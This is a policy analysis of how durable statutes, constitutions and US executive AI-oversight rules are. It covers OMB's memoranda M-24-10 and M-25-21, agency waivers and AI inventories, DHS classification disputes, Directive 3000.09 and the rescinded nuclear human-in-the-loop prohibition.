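Studies of statutes count different events, and their results can seem to conflict. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal programs and found that Congress often restructures and ends them, contrary to the common belief that programs last forever. The study covered 2,059 programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Cuts and terminations rose when control of Congress changed party and spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration.

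Repeals of important laws are much rarer. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 for each two-year Congress. These usually removed only part of a law. Ragusa explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress* that Congress hardly ever repeals an entire law. In 1989, for example, it repealed major elements of a year-old Medicare law but left some of it in place.

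Both findings can be true because a program needs funding every year, while a statutory provision stays in force without it. Cuts to the program are therefore a more likely threat to the benefits officer than repeal of the provision.

Ragusa estimates that, for landmark laws since the 1950s, the chance that Congress repeals some part of a law rises for about ten years after passage, peaks in the fifth Congress, and then declines to about 4 percent after forty years. He argues that lawmakers discover flaws when a law first operates, and that the people who benefit from it later become hard to overrule. By this pattern, a statute passed in 2026 that requires human decisions would be at greatest risk around 2036. Software will probably improve a great deal in that decade, and each improvement will give opponents a new argument for repeal. The merit-staff rule of 1939 passed its period of highest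 risk long ago, but it now faces waivers.

Repeal also depends on who holds power, but Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that one party's control of the presidency and both houses predicts it only weakly. Repeals come mainly from united majorities that have recently returned after a long time out of power, with a backlog of laws they dislike. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* gives the example of 1995, when Republicans took both houses after decades as the minority. For such a majority, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity raises the probability of repeal by 208 percent, roughly tripling it. More unity makes no difference for a majority that has held both houses for the past decade.

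Ragusa also compared every type of bill introduced over sixty years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass. A new law can include something for many different members, while a repeal only restores the old policy. This finding is somewhat reassuring for supporters of a statute requiring human decisions, but his forecast for the Congress of 2025 and 2026 is less so. He expected repeals to be minor and thought the Inflation Reduction Act's energy subsidies had a good chance of surviving. In July 2025 Congress cut many of those subsidies short by amendment, which Ragusa had explicitly distinguished from repeal. A later Congress could likewise weaken a human-decision statute by changing "personally decided" to "may review", and a count of repeals would not include that change.

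*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examines amendments to significant laws. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage both affected the chance of later amendment. Executive orders show the reverse pattern, lasting longer when a president signs them under divided government. A president constrained by a hostile Congress may write a modest order that nobody bothers to revoke, whereas a statute negotiated between two parties may contain vague or clumsy terms that each side hopes to improve later.

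Broad support therefore does not reliably protect a statute. A statute requiring human decisions might pass with votes from legislators who distrust technology companies, others who distrust the government and others who want to protect public jobs. They would agree on the wording that requires an officer to decide, but perhaps not on what it should mean in practice, and the first dispute over its meaning could lead to attempts to amend it.

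Durability studies can also count a statute as intact when nobody carries it out. In 1995 Congress required the American embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem, but let the president postpone the move for six months at a time on national security grounds. Lowande and Poznansky recount how Clinton, Bush and Obama kept postponing it. The embassy stayed in Tel Aviv until 2018, although the law had been in force for more than two decades.

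### Constitutions

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 constitutions in the study, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. A constitution counts as replaced only when political leaders change it without following its own amendment procedure, so even a complete rewrite counts as the same constitution if they follow that procedure.

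Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* puts the median lifespan of a constitution at nineteen years, and one version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of seventeen. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, the most of any country.

The survival figures for constitutions and executive orders aren't directly comparable. About three-quarters of the world's constitutions had ended by 2006, and about three-quarters of American executive orders were still formally in force in 2021, but this doesn't show that executive orders are more durable. The constitutions include those of countries with coups and revolutions, while the orders all come from one stable country, where obsolete orders can stay on the record for decades. A fair comparison would follow similar rules at different legal levels in the same country, which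 these studies don't do.

The explanation from Elkins and colleagues is more useful here than the averages. They treat an ambitious executive as the main threat to a constitution. Such an executive weighs the benefit of breaking a limit against the consequences, which depend on whether other officials and citizens will enforce it. A war or an economic crisis raises the benefit. If amendment is easy, the executive may change the limit lawfully instead of discarding the whole document. An easy amendment procedure, detailed text, and the involvement of many groups in writing and maintaining the document help a constitution last.

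Easy amendment helps a constitution survive by letting people change its parts, but it also makes a human-decision clause easier to remove. Norway's constitution dates from 1814 and is the second oldest in force. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports Ginsburg and Melton's view that it is a better model than the American one, which they consider an outlier because it is short, hard to change and the work of a small group. Norwegians have made 316 amendments to theirs, according to The Local. Any such amendment could remove a human-decision clause and leave the constitution in force. A clause can also outlast its constitution, because drafters often copy clauses from the old constitution into the new one.

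American states amend their constitutions far more often than the country amends the federal one. Woodward-Burns, in *American Reconstitution*, counts 17 federal amendments since 1791 and about 6,000 amendments to nearly 150 state constitutions, or roughly 40 per constitution. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, argue that frequent amendment can be a way to control those in power. In their account, many constitutions, including those of American states, contain long and specific instructions that leave officials little discretion, and people revise the instructions when officials find a way around them or circumstances change.

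A detailed state constitution that is easy to amend is perhaps the most promising constitutional model for a human-decision requirement. A federal clause would have to be general enough to last a century, and the executive would interpret most of it. A state constitution could say how many cases an officer may decide in a day, and voters could change the number when the software improved. Brown (2018) finds that state supreme courts strike down more state actions where the constitution is longer, which is some evidence that detail has legal effects. But they also strike down more where the constitution is amended less often, so frequent amendment may offset some of the effect of detail. A governor with enough popular support can also use an easy amendment procedure to remove the limit.

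### Constitutional promises and government practice

A constitutional clause can last for a century without anyone obeying it. In *Sham Constitutions*, Law and Versteeg (2013) compared the rights that national constitutions promised with how governments treated people over about three decades. They found that the number of rights a constitution promised was a poor guide to how people were treated. Some governments honored most of a long list of promises, others broke nearly all of theirs, and some promised little but protected more than their constitutions required.

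Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, used data on 194 countries to test which of six political rights affect government behavior. They separated rights that people exercise through organizations, such as forming unions or political parties, from rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech. Constitutional protection was associated with greater government respect for the organizational rights, but they found no comparable effect for the individual ones. They argue that a union or party has members, money and a reason to defend the right that lets it exist, while an individual whose rights the government violates usually has to find help first. Causation may partly run the other way, because countries with strong unions are more likely to put union rights in their constitutions.

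The right to have a human decide one's case belongs to individuals, and the people who need it most are badly placed to defend it. A family whose benefits have stopped may not know that software made the decision, and has more urgent expenses than a lawyer. The officers who decide cases are easier to organize, and their union, which would resist repeal, could also count vacancies, publish caseloads and go to court. To make the rule work, a legislature could give the union and claimants' associations the right to see the department's records and to sue when officers stop deciding cases.

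## Replacement, waivers and compliance under US civilian AI directives

The main American rules on human oversight of government AI have already been through one change of the party in the White House. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. The detailed duties were in a memorandum from the White House budget office, and a second memorandum has kept most of them in force.

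### How the order fell and the duties stayed

Biden's order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write rules for agencies' own use of AI. OMB published a draft two days later and took comments until 5 December 2023 (*Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, 2024). On 28 March 2024 it issued the final text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024), usually called M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using that AI.

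Those practices had been mandatory for seven weeks when President Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Biden's order, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The revocation didn't address what agencies had already done under that order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), so M-24-10 stayed in force for another 73 days. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of the policies he had inherited and required OMB to revise its AI memoranda. On 3 April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), signed by its director, Russell Vought.

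The administration said it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. Executive Order 14179 set a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". In a White House (2025) announcement, federal technology official Greg Barbaccia said agencies had fallen behind "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Vought told agencies to remove requirements that hold back innovation, but also to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

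The safeguards survived partly because of statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, and a 2022 act requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Trump could revoke Biden's order, but Congress still required OMB to issue a memorandum. But neither act requires a human to review an AI system's decisions, so they don't explain why the new memorandum kept human oversight.

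Politics probably explains more of that. Trump himself had signed an order on trustworthy government AI in December 2020, which M-25-21 cites. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and many had spent a year building review procedures that a full repeal would have wasted. In a March 2025 letter published by the ACLU (2025), researchers and civil rights groups urged Vought to keep the inventories and the minimum practices. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*) that the continuity shows wide support for such guardrails.

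The surviving duties may also have lasted partly because they leave agencies a lot of discretion. The new memorandum dropped several of the duties that gave agencies less discretion.

A study of how long executive orders last would count Biden's order among the minority that presidents revoke. It would not show that most of the oversight duties survived, or how the duties changed.

### What the new memorandum changed

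| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agencies must identify decisions in which AI may not act without additional human oversight | Agencies must ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Appeal to a person | Timely human consideration where practicable, for AI that affects rights; if an appeal is impossible, some other human oversight | Timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", for all high-impact AI |
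| Notice | Agencies must tell people when the use of AI leads to a decision against them | No such duty |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, except for fraud detection, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | Only in pilot projects, "when possible" |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, after a written finding | The same officer and the same test |
| Extra time | Up to one year, once, with OMB's agreement | No extensions, but a new deadline of 3 April 2026 |
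| Deciding that a listed use is exempt | The chief AI officer decides personally and reports to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing |

The change to the oversight clause matters most for whether humans must make the decisions. M-24-10 required each agency to identify the decisions its software could not make alone, which came close to requiring humans to make them. M-25-21 requires only oversight that suits the use. An agency could arguably comply by having an official check a sample of cases each month, even if software decided every case.

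The appeal clause now extends to AI that affects safety as well as rights. But "when appropriate" lets the agency judge whether an appeal is due, and a person who isn't notified may never learn that there is anything to appeal. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*, also list duties to assess fairness and mitigate algorithmic discrimination among the omissions.

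The right to opt out was probably the most expensive duty on the old list, because an agency must keep enough staff to handle everyone who asks for a person. It was already weak, since M-24-10 let the chief AI officer waive it if it would cause the agency "undue hardship" or if the human alternative would be less fair.

Both memoranda govern federal agencies' own use of AI, so neither would bind the invented district benefits officer if she worked for a state. If she worked for a federal agency, the family could normally have asked in advance under M-24-10 for a person to handle its case, and the agency would have had to disclose that AI had led to the payment being stopped. Under M-25-21, the family could get a human review afterwards if the agency considered one appropriate and the family found out that software was involved. The family couldn't sue under M-25-21, which by its own terms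 creates no rights for the public.

The replacement also postponed the deadline for adopting the practices by sixteen months, from 1 December 2024 to 3 April 2026. OMB had already granted 206 one-year extensions in 2024, according to *Federal AI use cases double in 2024, new report shows*, a repost on wizcazea.pages.dev that gives FedScoop's count. Those extensions would have expired around the end of 2025, so the new memorandum gave the uses they covered about four more months.

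M-25-21 doesn't apply to national security systems, which have their own rules, such as National Security Memorandum 25. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from M-25-21's minimum practices.

### Who can waive the practices

Under M-25-21 an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices, including human oversight and appeals, for a particular AI application. The officer must first assess the risks of that system and find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and can withdraw it at any time.

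An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard without OMB's approval and only has to report the waiver within 30 days. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency and for deciding whether a safeguard hinders its use.

Public disclosure is the main check on waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) directed agencies to post a summary of each active waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026. If an agency keeps an AI use off its public inventory, it must still publish how many such uses have a waiver and how many practices it has waived for each. M-24-10 had already required agencies to publish a summary of every waiver, although Brookings treats this disclosure as new.

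No government-wide count of waivers seems to exist. In April 2026, FedScoop found no mention of waivers in most of the inventories, and the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The department had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for past lessons at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, so the review requirement didn't apply.

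The small number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies are following the practices, because agencies have an easier way to avoid them. A waiver lifts particular practices and must be recertified each year. If an official decides that a use isn't high-impact, none of the practices apply, and M-25-21 doesn't require yearly recertification. Agencies had made this decision for 110 uses of kinds that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

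### The inventories and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105 percent and FedScoop puts it at nearly 70 percent, because they use different totals for 2024. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register that takes its figures from OMB's file.

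The number of uses under the stricter rules rose from 2024 to 2025, but their share of all reported uses fell. Uses that affected rights or safety made up about 16 percent of the 2024 total, and high-impact uses made up 12 percent of the 2025 total. The fall may partly reflect a narrower category, but part of it comes from NASA, which went from 18 reported uses to 425 after it began to list research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent.

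Agencies apply the high-impact label unevenly. The Department of Veterans Affairs classed 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services, which reported more uses than any other agency, classed 2 of 447. Some of the gap reflects different work, since a hospital system uses AI in diagnosis and a research agency mostly doesn't. But it is hard to believe that the main federal health department has only two uses that significantly affect anyone's rights, health or access to services.

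Agencies prepared unevenly for the deadline. They were supposed to publish compliance plans by the end of September 2025, but FedScoop could find only about 20. A 43-day government shutdown that autumn delayed the inventories until January 2026.

When the deadline came, Veterans Affairs filled in the risk-management fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

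Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records-management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. These changes may well have been corrections, since an office assistant rarely determines anyone's rights. But an agency that reclassifies a tool just as the rules start to apply will look as if it is avoiding them, whatever its reasons.

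The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected the shutdown as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

M-25-21 set no penalty for agencies that kept using noncompliant high-impact AI. Only OMB could insist on compliance, and it serves the same president as the agencies that missed the deadline.

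Of the 445 high-impact uses, agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 and one in progress for 78. They called an appeal not applicable for 34 and left the field blank for the other 317. A blank field may mean that an answer wasn't required yet, because OMB requires the safeguard fields only for fully deployed uses, and many of the 445 are still in development or testing. The figures come from the consolidated 2025 file, which may not include what agencies added later.

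A more basic gap in the form is that OMB doesn't ask whether a human makes or approves the decision in a high-impact use, although human oversight is one of the minimum practices. OMB asks whether the use has had testing, an impact assessment and an independent review, and whether it has monitoring, trained operators, a fail-safe and an appeal process, but an agency could complete every field without showing who makes the decision.

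Auditors haven't yet filled this gap. In March 2026 GAO examined how well OMB's guidance deals with ten privacy problems that experts had identified, and concluded that agencies could use more direction. That audit didn't cover waivers or human review.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, have found fault with how two agencies handled AI requirements. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and its inspector general told it in September 2026 to improve its classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found "limited evidence" for the department's belief that its AI met federal requirements.

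### Homeland Security's reviewing humans

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often used its power to decide that a tool isn't high-impact. Its January 2026 inventory listed 205 active uses with a risk label, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not. The other 46 were of kinds presumed to be high-impact under M-25-21, but DHS decided they weren't. For most of these, it argued that the AI only supports a decision and isn't the principal basis for it.

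One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers pull information from records such as warrants. DHS says the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, an opinion piece by Froude (2026), says the department's general defence is that a human always reviews the output before acting.

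DHS made this argument before Trump's second term. Just Security criticised the department for labelling tools "non-rights-impacting" on the ground that a human reviewed the output. That category came from the earlier memorandum, M-24-10, which also used the "principal basis" test. The Trump administration inherited this loophole but made it easier to use by letting officials below the chief AI officer decide that a listed use is exempt.

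The text of M-25-21 supports both sides to some extent. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being a principal basis for the decision. But the memorandum states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a reviewer doesn't settle whether a use is high-impact. The definition refers to "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", and a decision can have more than one. If an officer relies equally on a computer's match and on an interview, the match should count as a principal basis.

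Froude uses DHS's surveillance towers to test the department's reasoning. The towers scan the border and alert agents when they detect what is probably a person. DHS says the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item" it was trained to recognise. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. That seems right, and an encounter with armed agents can affect someone's rights.

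Her broader argument is less convincing. She reasons that people can't disregard an AI system's output once they've seen it, so it always forms part of the basis for what they do next. But "a principal basis" must mean more than any influence at all, or almost every tool would be high-impact, including a search engine. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover a lot of harmless software, but an agency would find it harder to argue that its system is exempt.

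DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the two versions. The department had generally filled in the missing safeguards, but it had also removed some high-impact labels. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading an identity tool for travellers, and it deleted the safeguard information it had previously published.

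Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices don't apply if the project is limited in scale and duration. The department's inventory lists the tool as operational since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

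Some changes went the other way. DHS reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeal process was not applicable. ICE retired Hurricane Score, an algorithm that since 2019 had rated immigrants' likelihood of absconding from one to five. DHS also kept the high-impact label on Mobile Fortify, its controversial face-recognition app, although in January ICE still had no fail-safe, appeal process or finished impact assessment for it.

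The department's position is reasonable for some tools. Software that standardizes addresses or speeds up database searches doesn't obviously need an impact assessment, and if every such tool required one, officials might treat all assessments as paperwork. DHS did give a reason for downgrading the visa database in July, saying that officers use it as an advanced search function. But the database also uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and a match could easily become a principal basis for refusing someone.

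Sometimes the volume of material leaves little for a reviewer to decide. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that ICE plans to have nearly 30 contractors look for deportation leads on social media and has bought access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. The contractors can examine only what the software selects, so even if a person approves every lead, the software will have screened out everyone else.

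### The Department of Agriculture's missing staff

DHS has a human reviewer, but agencies short of staff may not. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. Will reports that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to people.

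It is easy to read too much into Rojas's remark, because he was talking about IT tools and AI agents rather than SNAP, and as one manager he did not speak for the department. He said he would give agents minimal privileges and let them run without a person only on a well-analysed network with a good risk framework and continuous monitoring. He also called for more regulation of AI. For a network tool, having a person check its report afterwards may be enough oversight.

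At the same conference, however, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week, and Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has argued that AI can free employees for the questions that need people. If agencies spent the saved hours on reviewing decisions, automation could strengthen human oversight. But M-25-21 does not prevent them from using the savings to cut more posts.

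If a benefits office loses half its reviewers, its managers might persuade the chief AI officer that human review has become "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The executive branch can therefore help create the grounds for waiving human review by cutting staff.

### Whether the named human decides

Even in a fully staffed office, the human may not have much of a role. Green concluded in a 2022 review of human-oversight policies that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed tools. The software in the studies he relied on is now out of date, but newer evidence is not much more encouraging. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair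 one. Those participants weren't government officials, and an officer with time, training and permission to disagree might do better. OMB could start to find out by asking agencies how many AI outputs their reviewers see and how many they reject. A low rejection rate could mean accurate software or inattentive reviewers, so agencies would also have to slip in cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

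## US rules on human judgment in weapons and nuclear launch

The American military has required human judgment in using autonomous weapons since 2012, well before civilian agencies had detailed rules on AI. Since then, presidents, legislators and one AI company have tried to put similar requirements into a presidential memorandum, several statutes and a contract. These all address the same government within a few years of one another, so they allow a more direct comparison of legal levels than most of the statistical studies do.

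### Directive 3000.09

The main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive revised in January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

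The standard can be met without a person approving each shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who reads it as "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" the military uses a weapon. A commander who studies an area and decides to send in a drone has exercised judgment in this sense, even if the drone then picks its own targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has never been clearly defined. The lack of a clear definition lets it cover both a missile-defense battery that must fire within seconds and a raid that takes days to plan, but it also leaves the department to decide what level of judgment was appropriate.

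Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition instead of the one for research. Some defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt, because attacks on a base or ship can come too fast for a person to respond to each one. Any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews for "urgent military need". A weapon with a waiver would still have to meet the standard, but the reviewing officials would not have checked whether it does.

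The directive has lasted fourteen years despite being one of the lowest-ranking kinds of legal rule, partly because it forbids so little. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He described the revision as routine, since the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. Commanders also have their own reasons to want predictable weapons, so the directive has had few determined opponents inside the military.

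### A nuclear rule that lasted nineteen months

In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, known as NSM-25, which his 2023 executive order had called for. It directed national security agencies to use AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy and safety. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those minimum practices.

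One of the framework's prohibitions barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing", the rule protected the role of people who assess warnings of an attack as well as the president's. A president who learns of an incoming attack may have only minutes to respond and must rely on what the warning system reports. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

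NSM-25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Biden's order was revoked in January 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework and its nuclear prohibition. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* called NSM-25 outdated and said that it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". EPIC, a privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 mentions civil liberties but gives agencies little information on how to protect them.

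The public text of NSPM-11 has no clause on human judgment over the use of force or nuclear launch. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, and it holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. It also defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so a lawyer could argue that software can't hold a place in the chain because it isn't an individual. But these provisions are weak support for a human-decision requirement, because a general can be accountable for a strike that software chose.

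NSPM-11 orders a classified annex, which may contain a nuclear rule, and the president still has sole authority to order a launch. The loss of the prohibition therefore doesn't mean that the administration plans to let software launch missiles. But the public can't check a classified rule, and a president could drop it without the public or most of Congress finding out.

### The overdue rewrite

NSPM-11 also gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but NSPM-11 doesn't say whether the standard of human judgment should stay. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the required update put the obscure directive at the center of an argument over whether the government has adequate guardrails for using AI to drop bombs.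 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as pending in late July and favored modest changes to the directive's definitions.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text probably still applies. The delay has helped the human-judgment requirement, because the existing rule stays in force until the department replaces it. The order to review the directive every year may be a longer-lasting change. Most defense secretaries could leave the directive alone under the ten-year cycle, but now someone has to decide each year whether the standard still suits the technology.

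### The board that can waive anything but a statute

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Basumallik and colleagues quote its main claims, that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy treats security authorizations, testing and contracting procedures as "blockers". It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement.

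Whether a rule binds the department thus depends on its legal level. The board has no power over the Constitution or acts of Congress. Read literally, its power does cover Directive 3000.09, the department's testing policies and its ethical principles for AI, because all are non-statutory. Regulations are a harder case because they are also non-statutory but may bind the department until it changes them by the proper procedure. A weak duty in a statute may therefore outlast a strong one in a directive, which gives supporters of a safeguard a new reason to look for a statute that requires it.

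It isn't clear that the board would waive the directive's reviews, which already have their own waiver process under the deputy secretary, and there seems to be no public case of the board doing so. It is more likely to waive testing requirements. Weaker testing would also weaken human judgment, because a commander who decides to release an autonomous weapon relies on evidence of how it will behave and would be closer to guessing without it.

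The Pentagon has a serious argument that a slow approval process protects no one if it leaves American forces with worse weapons. Drone software can become obsolete within months, and troops may die waiting for a system stuck in review. NSPM-11 adds that America's competitors already use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

Procurement law critics respond that the strategy lets officials negotiate away oversight that used to be a baseline. They also object that requiring AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" shifts the work of managing risk from the supplier to the government. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs have reduced the staff who would do that work. Their criticism is mainly about purchasing, but the combination of more power to waive rules and fewer people to judge when a waiver is safe is just as worrying for weapons. The need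 for speed is a much stronger argument for hiring enough reviewers to work fast than for letting a board skip the review.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on its rules. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons for it. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that describes the weapon, the rationale and how long the waiver should last.

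The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties because they are statutory, but none of them requires a human to decide anything. If the department deleted the human-judgment standard, it could comply with the law by explaining the deletion to the committees. If it cancelled the whole directive, the duty to report waivers would have nothing to apply to.

Suppose a company offers the Pentagon a swarm of drones that finds and destroys mobile missile launchers on its own. War breaks out, and on the first of the month the deputy secretary waives both reviews. The military could use the swarm that week, while the notice to Congress might arrive on the thirty-first. Members could then hold a hearing or cut off money, but the drones would already have chosen their targets. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department needn't send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected.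 They suggest requiring one, a small change that would make it harder for an emergency waiver to become permanent.

The fiscal 2026 act also orders a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, but by the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the department had set up the committee.

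Congress has used stronger language to keep private companies from performing a function. Tech Policy Press describes a clause in an annual defense bill that makes a missile-defense function "inherently governmental", so only federal employees or members of the armed forces may perform it. The clause appears to target companies that hoped to sell missile defense as a subscription. Like the merit-staff rule for food aid, it controls which people do the work and would exclude machines only incidentally.

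The fiscal 2025 act includes a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. NSPM-11 couldn't rescind this statement. But a statement of policy usually creates no duty that a court would enforce, and the word "should" leaves the executive room to decide what counts as a compromise.

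### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 that would write much of the Pentagon's directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specify what a system needs for people to exercise it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The bill would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement.

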